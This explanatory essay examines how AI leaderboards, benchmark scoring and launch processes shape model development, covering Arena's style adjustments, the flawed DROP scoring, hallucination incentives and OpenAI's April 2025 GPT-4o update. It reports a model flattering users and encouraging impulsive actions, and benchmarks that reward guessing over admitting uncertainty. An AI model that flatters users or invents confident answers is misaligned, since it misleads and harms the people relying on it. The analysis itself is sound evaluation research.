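Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes it proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescales the result and estimates its weight from the votes. Length had a weight of 0.249, about eight times the next largest weight. If one unit on the rescaled measure is a standard deviation, an answer longer by that amount would beat an equally good one about 56% of the time.

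The adjustment moved some models a long way. Models with close scores can share a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Every column uses the same votes. In the original ranking, Grok-2-mini's developers would have seen their model level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With both adjustments, it was 14 places lower, which might have prompted them to ask whether its answers were winning votes for their substance.

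Arena seems to have made the adjusted ranking its default by August 2025. That month, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announced that the new Search leaderboard would show unadjusted scores by default while the company studied how style affects search answers. The ranks in the table date from when the option launched a year earlier, so they show how much the choice of default can matter, but not what changed when Arena switched.

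Neither version is neutral. LMSYS acknowledges that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, so adjusting for length may take away credit the model deserves. The adjustment also leaves out other aspects of style. Chen, Chiang and colleagues found in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When they also adjusted for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. A ranking adjusted only for length and formatting can therefore still reward cheerfulness. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

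This case shows that a default can greatly change what a team sees, but not that it changed which faults any team fixed. LMArena reported in 2025 that the weights for style had been fairly stable, but these weights measure what voters like, so they would stay the same even if every developer's models had started giving shorter answers.

### A reading test that penalised correct answers

Defaults can also be hidden in the code that calculates a score. In late 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, added a benchmark called DROP to its Open LLM Leaderboard. DROP tests whether a model can find facts in a passage and then count, sort or calculate with them. Hugging Face ran it with a testing library from the research group EleutherAI.

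Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on other tests. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a blog post about the investigation, traces the low scores to two faults. The first was in the code that converts numbers to a standard form. If a model wrote "10" and then started a new line, the code did not recognise the number, so the output did not match the correct answer, 10.

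The second fault was the library's rule that an answer ended at the first full stop. This cut 12.25 to 12, and no model got any decimal answer right. A model could also answer correctly and then keep writing, because it was imitating the series of passages and questions in its prompt. The library then counted everything up to the next full stop as part of the answer.

DROP uses a version of the F1 score that compares the words in the model's answer with those in the correct answer. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the model gave the correct number, but the scoring code also counted six words from the text that followed. Even if the code had recognised the number, precision would have been 1/7 and recall 1, for an ordinary F1 score of 0.25. Better models often lost points this way because they were better at following the format of the prompt.

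People found the fault by looking beyond the scores. Hugging Face noticed that DROP results did not rise with models' averages on other tests. In the discussion under Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user traced the overlong answers to the library's default. A team from Zeno, which makes software for exploring eval results, examined five models and found the failure on decimals and the penalty for long answers. Here a tool for breaking down results helped people find a fault, though it was in the test and not in a model.

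When Hugging Face cut the existing answers at the first line break instead, DROP scores agreed well with the other results. But this could not restore the missing decimals, and correcting the scores properly would have required rerunning more than half of the examples. The full leaderboard update had already taken eight years of combined processor time. EleutherAI's library had followed the official DROP code closely, so fixing the problem required a new version of the benchmark. Hugging Face removed DROP about three weeks after adding it.

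Following the official code made results comparable with earlier ones, but it also preserved the code's mistakes and made a quick fix harder. The scores were low enough to look absurd. A default that lowered good models' scores by three points instead of forty might have stayed for years, because nobody would have had a reason to check it. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that Hugging Face later rebuilt the leaderboard around harder benchmarks, which produced a very different ranking.

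### What a better default can hide

A tool that directs people to some errors may direct them away from others. In the controlled CheckList study, however, people who had the list wrote more tests and found more bugs in total, so it did more than shift their effort from some errors to others. The Microsoft team also went beyond the researchers' ideas by adding its own tests, such as whether the model understood hashtags like "#IHateYou".

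But the comparison group started with no plan. A team with a mature set of tests might have to give up something useful to make time for a new list. The paper also doesn't report whether the unaided participants found any bugs that the others missed. And a grid of short examples is poorly suited to finding harms that develop over weeks of conversation, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. If a team takes a full grid to mean that it has tested everything, it may find such harms harder to notice.

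Making other views easy to reach should reduce this risk. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), ten machine-learning practitioners tried a tool that offered explanations in several formats. They often used all the formats and asked for a way to switch between them. Most answered the study's questions successfully, though they struggled with some background concepts. This result is more encouraging than that of Kaur and colleagues, but this study was also small, and its participants weren't working under a deadline.

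The experiments lasted between 44 minutes and five hours, and no real launch depended on them. Over several months, complaints and conversations with colleagues could correct for a poor first screen. The effect could also grow, because people who see the same screen every morning may stop thinking about what it leaves out. The Microsoft team said it would make CheckList part of its routine, but the paper does not cover a long enough period to show whether it did. In 2026, Sadeghi and colleagues were still calling for studies that track how leaderboard rankings affect people's actual choice of model, and for controlled experiments with new leaderboard designs.

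## What public leaderboards rank and leave out

A team can change the default view of its own tools, but it can't change a public leaderboard's formula, just as a law school can't change the formula used to rank it. That formula determines which faults lower the team's rank, and the team has more reason to work on those faults than on others.

### Combining benchmarks

The simplest way to rank models is to average their scores on several benchmarks, as Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard did. This works only if every model has been run on the same benchmarks, and it stops separating the best models once they all score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to put scores from different benchmarks on one scale, even for models that were run on different ones. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

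The index borrows a technique from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score it expects a model to get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from a large table of results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

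The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an index of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an index of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Because ARC-AGI separates the two models more sharply, it can place models of roughly this capability more precisely on the scale.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) sorts the benchmarks behind the index into five groups: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. None covers safety. Adding a safety benchmark might not change the ranking much, because the formula assumes that more capable models score higher. If stronger models were no less sycophantic than weaker ones, a sycophancy benchmark would get a slope close to zero. It would hardly affect any model's index, so a model that flattered users far more than its rivals did would keep its rank.

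This is reasonable for a measure of capability, which Epoch AI compares to an IQ test. It misleads only people who treat the index as a measure of overall quality. Even within capability, a single number doesn't show where a model is stronger or weaker. In Epoch AI's example, a model performs in mathematics like one with an index of 160 but has a general index of 155 because it does less well in other areas. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and readers who check them can see some of these differences.

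### Turning votes into scores

Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, needs a different method. Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and estimates the strengths that best fit the votes. The probability that model i beats model j is:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

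If models A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 67% of the time. The formula also predicts that A would beat C 75% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Arena converts the strengths to a scale like the one used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and 17 points about 52%.

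The prediction for A and C depends on the contests being alike. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) illustrates this with chess and tennis. If Tom beats Susan at chess and Susan beats Ronald at both games, Tom is probably better than Ronald at chess, but the results don't show who would win at tennis. What Arena's users ask also changes over time, and the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly half in January 2025. Of the 243 public models in the study, 205 had almost stopped appearing in new contests, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The inactive models' scores partly reflect what people were asking when those models were last active.

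Voters also compare answers only to the questions they ask, and only on qualities they can judge. Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes many long documents. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer may vote for a convincing answer that is made up.

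### When guessing is free

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most fixed tests reward models for making up answers, even though these tests have correct answers. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that is 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing.

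OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. In the table, a net score is the percentage of right answers minus the penalty times the percentage of wrong ones.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
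| Net score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Net score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Net score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher. Over 1,000 questions, it gives 20 more right answers than its newer rival and 490 more wrong ones. The ranking reverses if each wrong answer loses more than 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04. The newer model would also have matched o4-mini's accuracy by guessing at the questions it declined and getting just 4% of them right.

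Choosing a penalty is harder than showing that zero is too low. With a penalty of 1, both models score below 0, which is the score a useless program would get by answering "I don't know" to everything. The right penalty depends on what the model is for, since a wrong answer about a lift's weight limit can do more harm than one in a pub quiz.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that each question should state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess or abstain accordingly. If the penalty is L and the model is right with probability p, answering gains p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile when p is above 50%, and a penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%.

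### How common the scoring rule is

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers out of 10. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4 and a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer that contains invented facts.

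Some rankings leave out information that the benchmark already collects. SimpleQA counts declined questions separately, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes an ideal model as one that gives many right answers and few wrong ones, but people often report only the accuracy score. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, also measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. In mid-2025 this error was above 70% for most models, but accuracy remained the main score.

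Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a way to reduce hallucination. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. All four models gave fewer wrong answers. But their accuracy also fell, because some of the discarded answers were right, so a team that selected models by accuracy would have rejected the method.

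The experiment establishes that the incentive exists, but not how often real teams have acted on it. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which has the lower accuracy, and published the figures that make it look better, so the company could plainly see the difference. Customers and outside researchers who see only one column of a leaderboard are the most likely to miss it.

Scoring is also only one possible cause of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues trace its origin to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text but can't infer arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, from general patterns. They use scoring to explain why hallucination persists after later training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews two other explanations, a mathematical proof that no language model can be right about everything and human raters' preference for answers that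 agree with them. The proof doesn't rule out a model that declines to answer when unsure, but the raters' preference could sustain hallucination even if every benchmark changed its scoring.

### The best of 27 variants

Arena's scores have a different weakness, because developers can test several versions of a model before choosing one to release. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 randomly sampled contests between January and March 2025 and identified the companies behind unnamed models. Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten. The researchers found no academic laboratory testing models privately, and believe only some developers knew they could.

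Choosing the highest score raises it even when the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models have the same true score, and that chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of σ. Any one score has a 97.4% chance of being less than 1.95σ above the true value. The chance that all 27 are below that level is 0.974²⁷, or about 50%. So the best of them is more than 1.95σ too high about half the time. Its average excess is slightly larger, because the maximum is occasionally very high:

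E[best] − true score = σ ∫ x · 27 φ(x) Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0σ

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The integrand multiplies each possible value x by the chance that one of the 27 models gets that value and the other 26 get lower ones. The same calculation gives 0.56σ for the best of two models, 0.85σ for the best of three and 1.54σ for the best of ten.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to Arena without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. Chance could then easily produce a 17-point gap, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. A 22-point advantage means winning 53% of votes instead of 50%.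 Few users would notice that difference, but it could move a model up several places.

The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, which had done well on different benchmarks. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real preference among Arena's voters. New votes would gradually erase a lead due to luck, but not one due to preference. If voters did prefer the higher-scoring version, a developer who picked it would be choosing it for qualities that voters reward, such as a cheerful tone, and might pass over a more accurate version.

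### Unequal data and the operators' reply

Private testing also gives a developer more of the questions that Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. To test how useful this data could be, the researchers trained three versions of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. On a test made from Arena prompts and judged by another model, the versions beat a fixed rival 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. The Arena data did not improve their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

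Arena's *Our response* disputes parts of the study. It says the study put the share of open models at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about how to categorize models. The study gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, for a total of 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also rejects the claim that private testing can add 100 points to a score, saying the plotted numbers are unrelated to its leaderboard. This objection is stronger. One passage of the study gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20 variants. The real submissions produced gaps of 17 and 38 points.

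On private testing, Arena replied that "we only publish the score for the model they release publicly". Willison points out that this doesn't answer the main criticism, because a company that has seen its private scores can release the model with the highest one. According to The Decoder, Arena also said that it tried to meet every developer's request for testing, within its capacity. Equal access would be fairer to competitors, but the public would still see only the scores of the models that companies chose to release.

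Several of the researchers, including Singh and Nan, work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of their models less often than its rivals. Their interest is a reason to check their interpretation carefully, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of choosing a maximum.

Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, to Arena. Sadeghi and colleagues describe it as substantially different from the model Meta released to the public, so a developer who chose Llama 4 for its rank would not have been using the model that was ranked. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.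 If he is right, the people who prepared the submissions knew about the differences, and the ranking misled outsiders more than it misled them.

### Whether ranks steer researchers

Meta privately tested 27 variants, which suggests that at least one large company cared a good deal about its rank, though such tests can also help a developer learn about a model. It is less clear that ranks influence the much larger number of researchers who use models.

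Interviews by Sadeghi and colleagues at the University of Waterloo suggest that leaderboards have a modest direct effect, since most of the eight researchers barely knew of them and relied on colleagues' advice. One language researcher estimated that 90% of their model use came from recommendations. A computer systems researcher picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to become popular in the lab. Only the language researchers felt pressure to compare their work with top-ranked models. Those who study how people use computers said their field accepts papers based on older models.

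Colleagues' advice may itself come from leaderboards, so the indirect effect could be larger. The interviews can't measure this effect because the researchers didn't trace where each recommendation came from.

Eight interviews are enough to show that these habits exist, but not how common they are. Five of the eight participants were largely unaware of leaderboards, and even in a random sample that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 24% to 91%. Sadeghi and colleagues recruited through one university department and personal contacts, and six of the eight were students. Three language researchers are too few to characterise a field. One person carried out and coded all the interviews, though participants could correct written summaries of what they had said. The study also doesn't show how a company that trains models responds to its rank.

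Studies of the field's history make a stronger case for influence than the eight interviews do, because they can follow changes over decades. Shared benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, quickly drew many research groups to the same task. Sadeghi and colleagues cite work by Campolo, who describes a research culture focused on the present, in which frequent benchmarking can favour small improvements over riskier long-term projects. But computing power and commercial investment grew over the same period, so the effect of the rankings is hard to isolate.

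Branford and Kraft make the most far-reaching criticism. They argue that a leading score brings a laboratory prestige, citations and trust, and that these rewards go increasingly to rich companies as competitive models become more expensive. Other groups then have less influence over which problems the field considers important. On this view, the harm results from many choices that are each easy to defend, and nobody has to act wrongly. For example, a reviewer can reasonably ask for a comparison with the best model, but one of the Waterloo interviewees couldn't afford to run the larger models that reviewers asked about.

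Branford and Kraft also cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, which found that more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or none at all. Slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. This supports the charge that the field gives some scores more authority than they deserve. The further claim that rankings have prevented better research requires a comparison with a field that developed without them, but Branford and Kraft's argument is mainly philosophical.

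### Where safety results appear

If leaderboards direct effort, it matters whether they include safety. The ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined test general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, following instructions or helpfulness, and none is mainly a safety test. The same is true of the examples they list from Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cover science, general knowledge, programming, mathematics and expert questions. Kalai and colleagues chose these examples to study how benchmarks treat uncertainty, so the selection doesn't show how many developers test for safety or publish the results elsewhere.

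Safety tests exist but are often less prominent. HELM is a collection of hundreds of tests, which its operators summarise in much smaller leaderboards. They list the capabilities leaderboard first. A separate safety leaderboard includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. For example, a Christian and a Muslim run from an explosion, and the model must say who probably planted the bomb.

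Developers also publish safety results in their own documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* reports the share of answers that comply with the company's rules on a set of difficult prompts. OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, because its older tests had become too easy. This is a sensible way to find faults, but OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Other companies haven't necessarily run the same prompts, so customers can't use the figures to compare OpenAI's model with a competitor's.

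Developers that compare safety directly may still combine it with other qualities. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, gives the example of a 2022 Anthropic paper in which one chart reports a single accuracy score for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

### What leaderboards make possible

Without public rankings, people would have to choose between models some other way. The Waterloo interviewees often relied on a colleague's recommendation or a familiar brand. People could also go by companies' own claims, though several interviewees distrusted them. A flawed ranking can be better than these alternatives, particularly for someone who has no expert colleague to ask.

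A common measure also makes selective reporting harder. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only the benchmarks on which their models do well, so it runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad scores. Independent evaluators can still have financial ties to developers, though. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by Epoch AI, and that neither organization disclosed the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

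Public data let outsiders check the rankings as well as the models. Singh and colleagues could examine about two million contests largely because Arena had released so many of its records. Outsiders can't examine a company's private dashboard in the same way unless someone leaks it or a court orders the company to disclose it.

Leaderboards can also draw attention to weaknesses. One of the language researchers in Waterloo looked for subjects on which top models did badly, because those subjects left room for new research. Five of the eight interviewees wanted separate scores for different tasks, and some asked for rates of failure and hallucination, which would have let them use a ranking to find faults.

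Small teams have the most to gain from a ranking that treats everyone alike. A university group can't afford to recruit thousands of people to compare its model with Google's, but Arena's volunteers make those comparisons for free. The 41 fully open-source models in the study received 8.9% of Arena's data, a small share but far more feedback than most of their makers could have collected alone. Singh and colleagues want to keep Arena but change its rules. They recommend that it publish every score, limit each developer to a stated number of private variants, such as three at a time, and choose which models to show based on how uncertain their scores are. With three equally good variants, picking the best would add about 9 points on average instead of 22, and publishing all three scores would let readers see how much of the lead was luck.

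## Which findings can stop a release

A poor rank on a public leaderboard can embarrass a developer, but it can't stop a launch. Managers inside the company decide that, and the findings they consider don't all have the same standing. The process that OpenAI described in spring 2025 included three kinds:

| Kind of finding | Example at OpenAI | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Tests of direct harm by malicious users | The launch stops |
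| Recorded eval | Tests of hallucination and deception | Staff follow the trend |
| Judgement with no formal standing | Vibe checks | Testers can try to persuade the managers |

If a model fails a release gate, anyone who still wants to launch it has to justify an exception, but if a tester complains or an eval that the team only records gets worse, anyone who wants to wait has to justify the delay. A team can therefore recognise and record a failure, then release the model without anyone having decided that the failure was acceptable.

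### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For the April update, engineers trained many versions with slightly different recipes. They wanted the model to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data.

One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

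A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and users' ratings for 20%, the frank answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.6. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4, and training makes flattery more likely.

OpenAI ran A/B tests on some users with a handful of versions that had scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In early 2023, when he first arranged for an outside firm to track usage, some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product.

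OpenAI then gave HH to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a vibe check. A team member said that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and praised users in over-the-top language. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could confirm or refute this impression. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

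OpenAI went ahead with HH because users in the trial had responded well. It began the release on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman announced that the update had improved intelligence and personality. Users immediately complained about the flattery. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, including fuelling anger, encouraging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

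By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a March update called GG. The rollback took about a day. But GG was also too flattering. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost the March gains in mathematics, science and coding.

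### The argument for launching

In its postmortem, OpenAI describes the choice as whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Its reasoning can be reconstructed as follows:

1. The offline evals found no serious fault.
2. Users in the A/B test liked the new version.
3. If the version had a serious fault, the evals or the A/B test would probably have shown it.
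4. The testers' unease was subjective and therefore weaker evidence.
5. So OpenAI should release the update.

The assumption that the tests would have shown a serious fault is weak. No launch eval measured sycophancy, so a sycophantic model could score as well as a sound one. The A/B test was misleading because people often like agreeable answers. Goodhart's law also applied, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to judge it.

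The trial also measured reactions too early. OpenAI admits in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the rollback, that it focused on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who gets praise for a bad business plan may give the response a thumbs-up that day and lose money on the plan months later.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the testers' unease could have mattered. Suppose one update in ten is badly sycophantic, so the odds are 1 to 9. Each finding multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the model is sycophantic divided by its probability if the model is sound.

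| Finding | Probability if sycophantic | Probability if sound | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good offline scores | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Win in the A/B test | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Uneasy testers | 60% | 20% | 3 |

If the findings are otherwise independent, the odds of sycophancy become 1/9 × 1 × 1.6 × 3, or about 0.53, a probability of 35%. The win in the A/B test alone raises the probability from 10% to 15%, although people at the launch meeting would have counted it in the model's favour. At those odds, waiting is better unless delaying a sound update is more than about half as bad as releasing a sycophantic one.

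The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's postmortem, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the evals and A/B tests over the vibe checks. OpenAI could also have turned its testers' complaint into a quick test, rather than simply obeying or overruling them. Staff could have written 200 prompts containing poor plans or false claims and counted how often each version praised them. If the old version did so 20% of the time and HH 40%, the gap would be more than four standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. Anthropic had developed an eval for sycophancy in 2022, so such a test was feasible.

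### Blind spot or accepted risk

OpenAI attributes the launch to a blind spot in its evals and metrics. It says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about a more specific warning, saying the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

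Both accounts could be true. The team may have used the word in Slack while the people deciding on the launch heard only that the model felt slightly off. If so, the most useful part of the warning didn't reach them. Neither account describes the final meeting in enough detail to settle this.

OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk. A researcher had identified it in 2021, and OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. The company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and had begun work on evals for it. But its managers probably didn't know how sycophantic HH would be. A launch test could have shown them, so the lack of one is a good explanation for their misjudgement, though it doesn't explain why they had left the test unfinished.

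The desire for growth could explain both the unfinished test and the launch. OpenAI needed to attract users and investors, and HH brought people back more often. But a manager who believed that people return to a product because it helps them would have made the same choice. The quick rollback is also some evidence that managers had not knowingly accepted this much flattery, although public ridicule gave them a commercial reason to act.

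The company's decision to restore GG is better evidence of a deliberate trade-off, because it already knew about the problem. It accepted some sycophancy in return for better mathematics, science and coding. This looks more like a preference for capability than for growth, though a more capable chatbot also attracts users.

Later evidence is mixed. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered people less, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by year-end. The message and memo show how strong the pressure for growth was six months after the April decision, but not how much it influenced that decision.

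The most likely explanation for HH's launch is that testers noticed the fault, at least vaguely, but managers gave more weight to numbers that could not show it. Growth made those numbers especially welcome. At Facebook, by contrast, researchers had described the harm in writing before Zuckerberg required the remedy to protect the company's metric.

### How ordinary product teams decide

Most companies that build on AI models have nothing like OpenAI's launch process. In 19 interviews presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, van der Maden and colleagues found that informal checks were often a team's first evidence and sometimes its most trusted. One practitioner called them "irreplaceable". Another said the most important evaluation was an individual designer's impression.

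A score can block a release only if somebody has chosen a threshold and has the authority to enforce it. Many of the teams lacked one or both. Some practitioners didn't know whether a score of 40% was good or bad. The interviewee whose colleagues had no plan for a groundedness score of 0.5 also asked them whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, and nobody answered. Groundedness was itself a compromise, chosen because product managers objected to it least.

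It is harder to block a launch over a failure when its cause is uncertain. A chatbot's answer depends on the model, the instructions, the document search and several other components. If six components have two settings each, there are 64 combinations, and a low overall score doesn't show which component to change. A manager may reasonably hesitate to delay a product when nobody can say what the team would do with the extra time.

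Late findings are even less likely to stop a release. The practitioner who described colleagues launching a product despite bad news added that the team was then "stuck with known issues that nobody's ever going to invest in". Others described earlier problems. One said that some teams launch without any evaluation, and another said that early user studies mattered only if they helped the project win funding. In such a team, a study that finds a serious fault threatens the project's funding as well as its launch date.

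Van der Maden and colleagues also summarise a study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Teams there spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing. Only 36.3% had proper ways to evaluate their products, and 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc. So even at a company with Microsoft's resources, many teams have little more to go on before a launch than what people noticed while trying the product. Neither study reports how often a bad result stopped a release.

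Practitioners may trust hands-on judgement more than their organisations do. In an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, which the CHI paper also cites, 71% of people working on text-generation software trusted manual inspection more than automated measures. Most participants were academics, and the study predates ChatGPT. Still, the result fits Porter's view that numbers are most useful for convincing people who don't know whose judgement to trust.

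A few interviewees had made failed tests easier to act on. One listed outcomes the product must avoid, turned them into requirements and tied every test to a requirement. When a test failed, the team knew which requirement the product had broken and could intervene immediately. This works best for faults that the team can describe in advance, but many complaints about tone are too vague at first.

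### Which dangers get a gate

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers they treat most seriously. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example, and the version in force when HH launched was only ten days old. It has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a "High" threshold of capability and a more dangerous "Critical" one. The process has four main steps:

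1. Automated evals check whether a new model may have reached a threshold.
2. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from across the company. The group can ask for further evidence, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies.
3. If the model has reached the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, it needs them during development as well.
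4. The group makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

Managers therefore still make the final decision. But they have to base it on a written report, and the company promises to document the advisory group's decision and reasoning. Neither safeguard applied to vibe checks at the time.

To become a tracked category, a danger must meet all five of these criteria:

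- **Plausible:** there is a believable path from the AI system to the harm.
- **Measurable:** evals can closely track the dangerous capability.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** people could not already cause the same harm without advanced AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent it from following.

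Requiring a measurement makes sense for a gate that depends on thresholds, since a threshold on something nobody can measure would be arbitrary. But it also means a danger can lack a gate partly because nobody has built a good test for it. OpenAI lists some of these dangers separately for further research, including a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards.

The April version removed persuasion from the tracked categories. OpenAI said that the risks of persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of them need societal solutions. It said it would continue to address them in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. The framework's high threshold is meant to keep less serious problems from taking attention away from catastrophes, which is a sensible aim.

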